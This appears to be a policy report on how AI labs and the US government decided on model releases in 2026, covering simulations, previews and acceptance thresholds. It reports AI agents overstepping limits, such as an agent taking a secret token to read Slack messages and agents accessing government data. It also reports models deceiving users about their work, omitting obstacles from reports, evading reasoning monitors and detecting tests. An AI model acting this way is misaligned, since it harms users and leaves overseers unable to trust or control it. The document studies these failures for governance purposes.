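Coding agents are harder to simulate because they run commands that change files and other systems. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and Sol, using another model to imitate the tools' responses. A judge shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

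OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Serious misbehaviour means actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

The difference between the models is too large to be luck. But at Astra's rate, a million similar tasks a day would still lead to about 630 such actions. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra's advantage over Sol was much smaller in realistic settings than in OpenAI's honeypot. The simulation is probably the better guide to ordinary coding work, though OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness there too, in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. When tasks in which either model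 showed such signs are left out, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

The last step, checking the forecast after release, distinguishes this method from an ordinary test. OpenAI hasn't always managed it. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI said it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A lab that wants to rely on simulation for release decisions should keep the old version of the simulation running long enough to check its forecasts.

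Outsiders can use the method with public conversations, though less accurately. When Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

Companies that build on other firms' models can run simulations too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents on 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. The tests caught a server that lacked the software for reading the model's tool commands. But Nubank substitutes imitations for any tools that could change real records, so the simulations can't reveal delays or damage in the real systems. It uses simulation to decide which versions are worth trying on customers, and live results to decide which to keep.

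### Releasing to a few people first

A gradual rollout starts as a canary test on a small, random share of users, and the lab increases that share if nothing goes wrong. Because the sample is random, it includes the lonely teenagers and some of the attackers whom a vetted preview leaves out. At a billion sessions a day, a 1% rollout covers 10 million sessions on its first day. If the true rate of serious incidents were 3 per million, the lab could expect about 30 incidents that day, instead of 3,000 in a full release, and would almost certainly notice the problem if its monitoring worked at all.

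OpenAI finished rolling out its GPT-4o update in about a day, and the problem was clear two days later. If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of users over that weekend, and had read their complaints as well as counted their ratings, it might have spared most users the problem.

Gradual rollout gives less protection against misuse, because a determined attacker can open many accounts until one gets the new version, and a single success may do great damage. Gradual rollout also doesn't reveal slow harms any sooner than a preview would.

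### Starting strict and loosening later

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its biology safeguards sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in more detail. It consulted a range of experts, retrained the classifier on new examples and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. The new version, announced on 7 August, reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for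 professional biology research.

The 85% figure measures how much less the classifier interferes, but a lab could get the same figure by loosening the classifier so that it misses more dangerous requests. To show that the change was safe, Anthropic would also have to report how many dangerous requests each version missed and how well each resisted the same attacks.

Starting with strict safeguards is still a good way to learn from public use. While Anthropic was refining the classifier, most of its mistakes meant that someone got a worse answer about biology. A lab that starts with loose safeguards and tightens them after each incident also learns from its mistakes, but those mistakes hurt other people.

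### Whether the public should be the test population

OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o case that its tests would never catch everything, and that real use helps it spot subtle problems and learn what matters to people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, in every culture, and that one default personality couldn't suit them all. No preview reproduces that variety. Delay also keeps a better model from people who would benefit from it, and a long preview may teach the lab little more than a short one.

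The objection to learning from public use is that it makes the public the test population. Volunteers in a drug trial know that they are in one, and doctors watch them for side effects. ChatGPT's users had no such warning about the April 2025 update, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't proactively announce it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, cites press reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argues that the update made an existing problem much worse. Its author would "love to know how often this actually happens". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) followed up on a newspaper article about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling", and called for closer scrutiny of the risks. These accounts don't establish how many people the update harmed. The lack of a count is a weakness of testing on the public, because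 a chatbot's maker may never hear about the kind of side effects that a drug company has to record.

OpenAI also didn't need a wide release to discover GPT-4o's sycophancy. Its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and the company could have tested for it before launch. The argument that wide release is needed to find problems applies only to those a lab couldn't reasonably have looked for earlier.

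People would consent to OpenAI's planned alpha phase by choosing to join. But volunteers for early software tend to be enthusiasts, and someone in a mental health crisis is unlikely to sign up and send careful feedback. A random rollout reaches such people, but labs normally don't ask their permission. A lab could combine the two approaches by telling everyone in a random sample that they have a trial version and letting them switch back, though some of the people it most needs to hear from would leave.

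How much a lab relies on public use to test a system should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Wide use is a fair way to measure excessive blocking because it is easy to notice and reverse. Misuse that injures third parties is not easy to notice or reverse, and those people can't avoid the risk by switching to an older model.

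## Release decisions at OpenAI and Google in 2026, and who made them

OpenAI and Google held back three models in 2026 over safety concerns, either their own or the US government's. At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few companies for 13 days before releasing it to the public. Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the public for 13 days while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly on tests of its behaviour.

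### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

OpenAI opened its preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only about 20 companies, each of which the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. It had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve individual customers.

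OpenAI's main evidence about danger was that Sol, the largest version, fell short of the Critical level for hacking. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on, Sol found bugs and some of the parts needed for an attack, but it did not assemble a complete working attack by itself "under the conditions tested". OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release.

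Sol was below the Critical level, the only threshold anyone had stated beforehand. OpenAI's framework doesn't require a list of approved customers for a model below that level, so the list came from the government's request. Ten weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the Critical level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to organisations in the Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to get it "in the coming days". The more dangerous model therefore had the shorter preview, so a model's danger rating doesn't predict how long its preview will last. Astra's shorter preview is defensible because OpenAI had already delayed the model in August to strengthen its safeguards.

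OpenAI said that government officials supported a broad launch of GPT-5.6 unless further testing raised concerns, which was the closest thing to a condition for ending the preview. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did that testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. The department then cleared the model for wide release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, and OpenAI launched it on 9 July. Neither side had announced what sort of finding would count as a concern, and outsiders did not learn what had satisfied the officials.

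The government's tests probably revealed more about danger than a preview with 20 trusted partners. A fault that depends on how a company sets up its system could affect up to 15% of companies (3/20, by the rule of three) without appearing in any of the 20.

OpenAI agreed to the list, but it had reason to doubt that it could refuse. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Fable 5 off the market after Anthropic reportedly declined to pause it.

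### What the executive order says

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order about government review of AI models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

One is a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework for developers of such models. A developer can:

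- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. A lab that gives the government a covered model on 1 September could open a restricted preview on 1 October, offer the model to everyone on 2 October, and still have followed the order. The order doesn't specify how long the preview should last or what evidence should justify ending it. It therefore provides for no second review when the preview ends and hostile users first get access.

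The order's threshold also covers only a model's hacking ability. The NSA director must decide how much of that ability makes a model dangerous, but the order sets no test of whether safeguards contain it or whether the model stays within its instructions. There is some justification for classifying the threshold, because foreign governments might learn from a published test which abilities worry the United States. But classifying it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat all companies alike.

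BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days for the review and that some people in the industry had wanted 14. Trump called off signing that draft on 21 May. PBS quotes him as saying that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

Thirty days is enough time for a lot of testing. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) needed only a few days to make progress against Fable 5's safeguards, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first warning about it. Thirty days is too short to detect harms that build up over months, but almost any preview would be too short for that.

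The order could also help with a problem exposed by Project Glasswing, in which Claude Mythos Preview found software flaws faster than people could repair them. The order directed the Treasury and other departments to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry, to confirm vulnerabilities and prioritize patches. The clearinghouse might be able to count how many of the flaws found in a preview remain open, but the order doesn't make any release depend on that number.

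GPT-5.6 arrived 36 days before the deadline for the framework, so the government had to improvise. The Next Web describes the approved list as going further than the voluntary review in the order. The order provided for officials and developers to choose early partners together, but not for officials to decide when the public could have the model. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. The government got something very close to preclearance by asking for a limited preview and then clearing the broad release.

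### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. It had planned to release the model in October. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the fullest explanation of the decision in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026). Jain said the model was better than its predecessor in some areas but fell short on "scope and authorization", meaning whether it did only what the user had allowed, and on how it reported its work to users. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says the model was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond its task.

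These faults are worse together than separately. If an assistant deletes the wrong files and says so, the user may be able to restore them from a backup, but if it reports that everything went smoothly, the user may not find out until the backup is gone too.

Jain also described a trade-off for OpenAI, which wants a model to stay within its authorised scope but not to give up as soon as a task becomes difficult. A model could get a perfect score for staying in scope by refusing to do anything, so a useful bar must measure at least how often the model oversteps and how often it gives up on something it was allowed to do. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's honeypot would mean little if the model also gave up on easy tasks.

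The cancellation applied to only one model. GPT-6.1 Sol came out within days of it (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). OpenAI also said it would keep the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra and use it for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. It evidently thought further training could correct them.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of test results stopping a release. The decision also hurt OpenAI, since Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jain said that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users but gave no scores, so outsiders can't tell how high the bar is or how far below it the model fell.

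Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also left its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on sale. On the same day, AISI published its comparison showing that GPT-6 Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, found the model's simulated attacks concerning even though it often suspected it was in a simulation, because it "still attacks, including targets it stated were real". If OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra mainly against GPT-6 Astra, its baseline was a model whose own readiness was in doubt.

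### GPT-6.2 Astra and the unpublished bar

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

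OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, and six to nine weeks later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one part of reporting. The two decisions can be consistent. GPT-6.1 Astra also fell short on staying in scope, while GPT-6.2 Astra was at least as good as GPT-6 Astra at this, and OpenAI had a partial remedy for its weakness in reporting. Failing to mention a missing file may also be less serious than the deception Jackson describes, because it leaves a report incomplete, whereas claiming to have used the file makes the report false.

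These facts best fit a rule that a new model must behave about as well as the last one OpenAI released, but can do slightly worse on one measure if OpenAI can reduce that loss in some other way. OpenAI argued similarly for GPT-6 Astra when it emphasised that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this rule is inferred from only a few decisions, and other explanations would also fit. OpenAI might have a fixed limit for each kind of misbehaviour, or its leaders might have weighed the results afresh each time. They might also have been more reluctant to cancel a second model so soon after the first. OpenAI's public explanations don't include a value that would distinguish between these possibilities.

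The remedy is also incomplete, because instructions in Codex help only people who use Codex. A company that builds its own product on the model would have to learn about the problem and then write similar instructions itself. A proper acceptance criterion would specify whether the model has to pass with such instructions or without them.

OpenAI also has not published a value for its limit on how much harder its models may become to monitor. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. OpenAI presumably judged that these changes were within its limit.

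Comparing each model with the one before it can let standards slip gradually. Suppose OpenAI accepts a new version if its rate of some misbehaviour is no more than 10% higher than the last version's. After seven versions, the rate could be almost twice as high as at the start:

1.1^7 ≈ 1.95

No single comparison would have looked alarming on its own. OpenAI went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 in less than three months, so seven versions could come out in less than a year.

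Small differences are also hard to measure. If one model leaves out an obstacle in 3% of its reports and its successor does so in 4%, a tester needs about 5,300 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks was large enough to detect such a difference. A specially built test with 500 runs would usually miss it, and the lab might then report that the two models behaved about the same.

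### Gemini 4 Argon's 13 days

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and said it would withhold the model from the public for now, as AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Outside Google, only members of its Fairwind Program for security defenders could use it. Riley (2026) reports in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that the program has more than 650 member organisations, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon.

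Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing abilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Google was still strengthening its safeguards against people who might use Argon for cyberattacks or to develop weapons. It was also taking part in the government's voluntary process for access before release. Google reported that Argon resisted *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, better than any earlier Google model. Separate monitors watched Argon's reasoning and actions, and could stop it if it went beyond what the user intended.

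Schenck paraphrased Google as saying that it had to be convinced Argon was sufficiently robust before releasing it more widely. Subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan would then get access first. Google gave no measure of robustness and no date beyond "soon". It did publish results from 18 benchmarks, including a score of 77.9% on a test of long software engineering tasks, against 74.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It had also set the price for developers.

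In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access on 13 October for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, under the heading "now available for everyone". *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's safety work the same day. Google had not named a measure in September, so readers could not compare that work with a standard fixed in advance.

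Google's evidence that the public safeguards would hold must have come mainly from sources other than the restricted preview, such as red-teaming. Riley reports that Fairwind members and Google's staff were using a version of Argon without the cyber guardrails. They could learn how well the model helps defenders, and Fairwind's 650 organisations were a far more varied sample than the 20 companies that tried GPT-5.6. But they couldn't learn how often the public version's hacking safeguards would block honest work, which the GPT-5.6 preview, though limited, did test.

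Argon is still generally available in early December, although Google plans to redirect requests for it to another model on the 15th. Approved defenders can use a separate version, Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive. This arrangement resembles Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Should a company decide?

Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but that the decision should not have been OpenAI's. Jackson points to the company's record. Its models have repeatedly attacked outside organisations during internal work, and when its agents got into Australian government medical data, it apparently took weeks to tell officials. Jackson also argues that any AI company loses money by delaying a release, because the best model on the market attracts customers, and that its rivals have a reason to take advantage of the delay. Even if OpenAI keeps making responsible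 choices, companies that are further behind may not. Jackson wants regulation under which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London, similarly saw the cancellation as a reminder that technology companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe.

The argument about incentives is strong because it doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. A manager with an ambiguous test result will find it easier to believe the reading that lets the product ship. OpenAI's decision to cancel the release despite those incentives is limited evidence against the argument, because the public hears about cancelled releases but rarely about releases that a lab nearly cancelled. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o is one such case, and it became public only because the launch went badly.

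OpenAI accepted the government's list as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future releases. It said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. But it did not claim that companies should decide alone. OpenAI and Jackson could in principle support the same system if it had known rules.

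The objection is most convincing when applied to defenders. The executive order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to advanced security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and a list of 20 companies can't include many of them. The objection is less convincing about the burden of the preview, which lasted 13 days and which OpenAI wanted to use to study how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work.

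The government's record in 2026 is a reason to be cautious about giving it the final decision. It took Fable 5 off the market without publishing its order or reasons, and cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without a public standard. Governments also have their own interests. Trump worried about losing the lead over China, and some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic. Transferring the decision to officials would remove the profit motive, but it wouldn't by itself establish what a model has to achieve.

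The government's process might not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra either. It focuses on hacking ability, while OpenAI withheld the model because it exceeded its instructions and reported its work badly. An official who followed the order exactly would have had no test for those faults. The kind of regulator Jackson wants would need a wider remit, and probably access to the lab's internal test results.

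David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who advocates a pause in AI development, welcomed OpenAI's decision but thinks nobody understands AI well enough to predict whether a model will misbehave. If he is right, a regulator would have the same difficulty as a company, so changing who decides would accomplish little until better tests exist. But a regulator that recognised this could still demand a larger safety margin than a company under commercial pressure is likely to impose on itself.

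Sunil reports that Altman and Elon Musk supported Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for independent monitoring and regulation, while other competitors, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, dismissed the need for a coordinated slowdown. This disagreement supports Jackson's point about relying on voluntary restraint, because a voluntary system leaves out any company that declines to join.

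### Evaluators inside the labs

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement somewhere between making release decisions in private and asking the government.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

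OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could fix some weaknesses in earlier outside tests. Apollo, for example, had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators who stay inside the company can follow a model through training and see results left out of system cards. If such a team had been present in September and free to write about what it saw, the public might now know what standard OpenAI used.

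METR may be especially useful because it is present at both companies and can learn whether one accepts a result that the other would reject. Confidentiality will limit how much of this it can publish.

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have less power than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it is doing. If the evaluators think a model is unsafe, they can tell the company and later the public, but they cannot veto its release.

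The right to publish still gives evaluators some influence, because executives know that a critical report may follow a bad decision. That influence depends on when the report comes out. If an evaluator agreed to hold back a report for 30 days after launch, and the model stayed on sale for nine weeks, as Argon will, the report would appear almost halfway through that period. Any attack code that criminals had obtained would already be in circulation. A report published before the launch could affect the decision itself.

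A lab may reasonably want to redact the details of a jailbreak, but it could use the same power to remove the figure for how often the jailbreak works. Both arrangements are also voluntary, so evaluators may worry that they will lose access if they write harsh reports. A law that guaranteed access, as Amodei's proposed bill would, could reduce that worry without giving evaluators the power to decide on a release.

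### The decisions compared

| Release decision | Evidence cited | Threshold stated beforehand | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, first release | Bug bounties, expert attacks and automated attacks on safeguards | "Strong enough to reliably prevent misuse"; no value | Anthropic | Released 9 June; suspended 12 June after a government order |
| Fable 5, return | New classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases; government tests | None published | Commerce Department and Anthropic | Back on sale 1 July |
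| GPT-5.6 | Hacking ability below Critical; attacks on safeguards; CAISI's tests | Critical level for danger; none for ending the preview | OpenAI, at the government's request and then with its clearance | Public on 9 July, after 13 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's tests of scope and reporting | A "bar" with no published value | OpenAI | Withheld 28 September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Alignment results similar to GPT-6 Astra's, with more omissions in two tests | No published value | OpenAI | Released in November |
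| Gemini 4 Argon | Resistance to prompt injection; monitors; work on safeguards against misuse | Sufficiently robust; no measure | Google, which also took part in the government's voluntary process | Public on 13 October, after 13 days |

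## How explicit thresholds for leaving preview could be set

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet a threshold that OpenAI hasn't published. To make such a threshold explicit, a lab would have to state six things.

| Part | What the lab states | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What it will count | The share of legitimate security requests that the safeguards block |
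| Value | The limit | 1% |
| Confidence | How sure it must be that the true rate is within the limit | 95% |
| Evaluator | Who collects and judges the results | An outside company, using 10,000 requests drawn at random |
| Date | When it fixes the other parts | Before the preview opens |
| Consequence | What happens if the system fails | The preview continues until a revised classifier passes on new requests |

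The pass mark depends on how confident the evaluator needs to be. A classifier with a true block rate of exactly 1% would block 100 or fewer of 10,000 requests about half the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the evaluator would have to find no more than 83 blocked requests.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has published numerical limits for release. In the framework it issued in December 2025, xAI (2025) required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed.

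These criteria had a measure and a value but no stated confidence. An earlier version had the same figures, and a critical post about it, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out that xAI hadn't specified whether the 1 in 20 applied with or without jailbreaks. A model that passes without jailbreaks could easily fail with them. By June 2026 xAI had removed both figures. xAI (2026) now applies a "margin of security" and makes an "overall judgment" from all the evidence.

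### Gaps in the three systems

Readiness levels, drug approval and the labs' policies each cover only part of what is needed to decide whether to end a preview. "Empty" marks the places where one of them has no general requirement.

| | Readiness levels | Drug approval | Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The final version works in expected conditions, then in real operation; each project sets its own pass mark | At least one well-controlled trial that a useless drug would pass no more than 2.5% of the time | Empty, though OpenAI may block a launch over unreliability |
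| Behaviour | Empty, unless the team writes it into the requirements | Side effects recorded in about 1,500 people for a long-term drug, including 100 for a year | Alignment evaluations, with no published pass mark |
| Safeguards | Adversarial inputs, in the machine-learning version; empty on misuse of a working system | Empty for most drugs; tampering tests recommended for some opioids | "Sufficiently" low risk at OpenAI; at Anthropic, classifiers at least as robust as its first ones |
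| Remaining risk | A risk score for each requirement, in the machine-learning version, with no maximum | Benefits outweigh risks, in the FDA's judgement | A published explanation or a safety case, with no numerical limit |
| Plans for withdrawal | Empty, though a changed system goes back to level 7 or earlier | The FDA can withdraw approval; accelerated approval requires a confirmatory trial | Empty: labs can withdraw a model but name no result that would make them do so |

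The labs can't set thresholds for safeguards by copying the older systems, which barely address hostile users. They could quite easily set thresholds for withdrawal. A lab could promise, for instance, to suspend public access if a jailbreak at the top of Anthropic's severity scale went unfixed for three days. Labs that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must already tell regulators what would undermine their case for release, so they could publish those conditions and commit to what they would do if one were met.

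### Limits on estimated risk

Filling in the values is harder. One source for them is a *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries use them. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

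Two limits would suit AI previews well. A lab would keep a system in-house above the upper limit, offer it as a restricted preview between the two while improving the safeguards, and make it generally available below the lower one.

The labs' capability thresholds measure only part of the risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well prepared society is. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest starting from the risk. A lab or regulator would decide how much harm is acceptable, map the routes from a model's abilities to that harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, they want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them. A lab that exceeds a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have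 a veto, or pay for more outside tests.

Other industries don't offer an obvious threshold to copy. The yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

The right value also depends on how much the limit covers. American regulators used to limit each of three rocket launch dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same in total. An AI lab with separate limits for biology, hacking and misalignment could stay within each one while its total risk grew with every category it added. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that labs mostly judge risks one at a time and often don't explain how to add them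 up.

### Safety cases with a number in them

A safety case can connect a limit of this kind to test results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through one for an imaginary lab that sets a limit, *T*, on the harm it expects its assistant to add.

Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent a realistic route to disaster. Red-teamers then try to get answers with the safeguards on, and the lab records how many requests each person gets answered over time. When a red-teamer would have been banned, the lab lets them continue, to keep the test moving, and adds the time that a real attacker would lose to the ban.

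The lab next estimates how long an amateur would need to cause the harm without the assistant, with an unguarded version, and with the guarded one. It combines these times with an estimate of how long amateurs are willing to keep trying. If beating the safeguards takes longer than the answers would save, the assistant is little use to them. The added risk is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk without it, and the lab doesn't release the assistant if this exceeds *T*. After release, the red team keeps attacking the safeguards, and the lab must repair them or restrict access before the estimated added risk reaches *T*.

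This is close to a complete acceptance criterion, and unlike a simple refusal rate, it measures something that matters to attackers. Its main weakness is that it covers only amateurs with less than $30,000 to spend. Covering organised criminals would require a separate case, with red-teamers at least as skilled as they are.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers generally use safety cases. In their field, safety engineering, a safety case starts with a system's development and continues until its retirement. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI researchers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues warn that such a safety case can become "paper safety", a document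 that merely approves a decision already made.

A lab could avoid some of this by writing the case before a preview opens and marking the claims the preview is meant to test. If the claims and evidence were the same at the end, the preview would have added nothing to the case.

Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning safety cases into rigid standards, because a case should change with the system. A lab can follow this advice and still use a fixed limit if it revises the argument as it learns more but leaves *T* unchanged. Ziosi and colleagues raise the more basic concern that safety cases were designed for mature technologies and work less well when risks are numerous and poorly understood. A thorough argument about known dangers may then give false confidence about unknown ones.

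### Comparison with an existing system

A lab can avoid estimating a new model's absolute risk by requiring it to be no riskier than something people already accept. European transport regulators have a similar principle, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. METR's (2025) template for a lab's safety framework includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models". Comparison is attractive because a lab can run the same test on both models, and some of the test's flaws will affect them equally.

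The result depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Koessler and colleagues add that if labs include rivals' expected releases in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. They also want increases stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

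A lab can keep its standards from slipping from one model to the next by comparing every new model with the same reference model. It can also set an absolute limit in case the reference model wasn't good enough.

These approaches suit different parts of the decision. A lab can measure excessive blocking directly, so it needs only a numerical threshold. For behaviour, comparing the model with a fixed reference is probably the best available method, because alignment evaluations don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in real use. Safeguards need a safety case, since the evidence about them comes from several kinds of attack. Of these approaches, only a risk limit addresses whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

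### Why developers' criteria differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term *if-then commitments* for labs' promises to add safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that these commitments need a measurable threshold for the danger, another for the safeguards, and evidence that meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the risk tolerable. They found that the labs' policies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

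Companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues report that crossing a threshold can stop a release or further development at Meta, while at Anthropic and OpenAI it triggers stronger safeguards. Many developers leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code requires. This margin is meant to account for a model improving after its assessment, tests that fail to draw out its full ability, and people bypassing the safeguards.

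In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents for every company. AI companies choose their own limits, so two of them could reach opposite decisions from the same test results without either breaking its own rules.

### From 20 firms to 100 million users

The effect of ending a restricted preview can be estimated with a simple product:

Expected harm = users × share who are malicious × chance of bypass × added harm per success

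The chance of bypass is the probability that a malicious user gets past the safeguards within a year. Added harm is harm beyond what that user could have done with other tools. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Preview with 20 firms | General availability |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 | 100 million |
| Share who are malicious | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of bypass | 50% | 1% |
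| Added harm per success | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm per year | $10,000 | $100 million |

The expected harm is 10,000 times as high after general release as during the preview, even though the public version has much better safeguards. The preview has so few malicious users (0.002 on average) that its safeguards barely matter. The public version has 1,000, of whom ten succeed.

Because the formula is a product, a tenfold error in any factor causes a tenfold error in the result. The lab therefore most needs evidence on the factor it knows least about.

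| Factor | Illustrative range | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million to 200 million | $50 million to $200 million |
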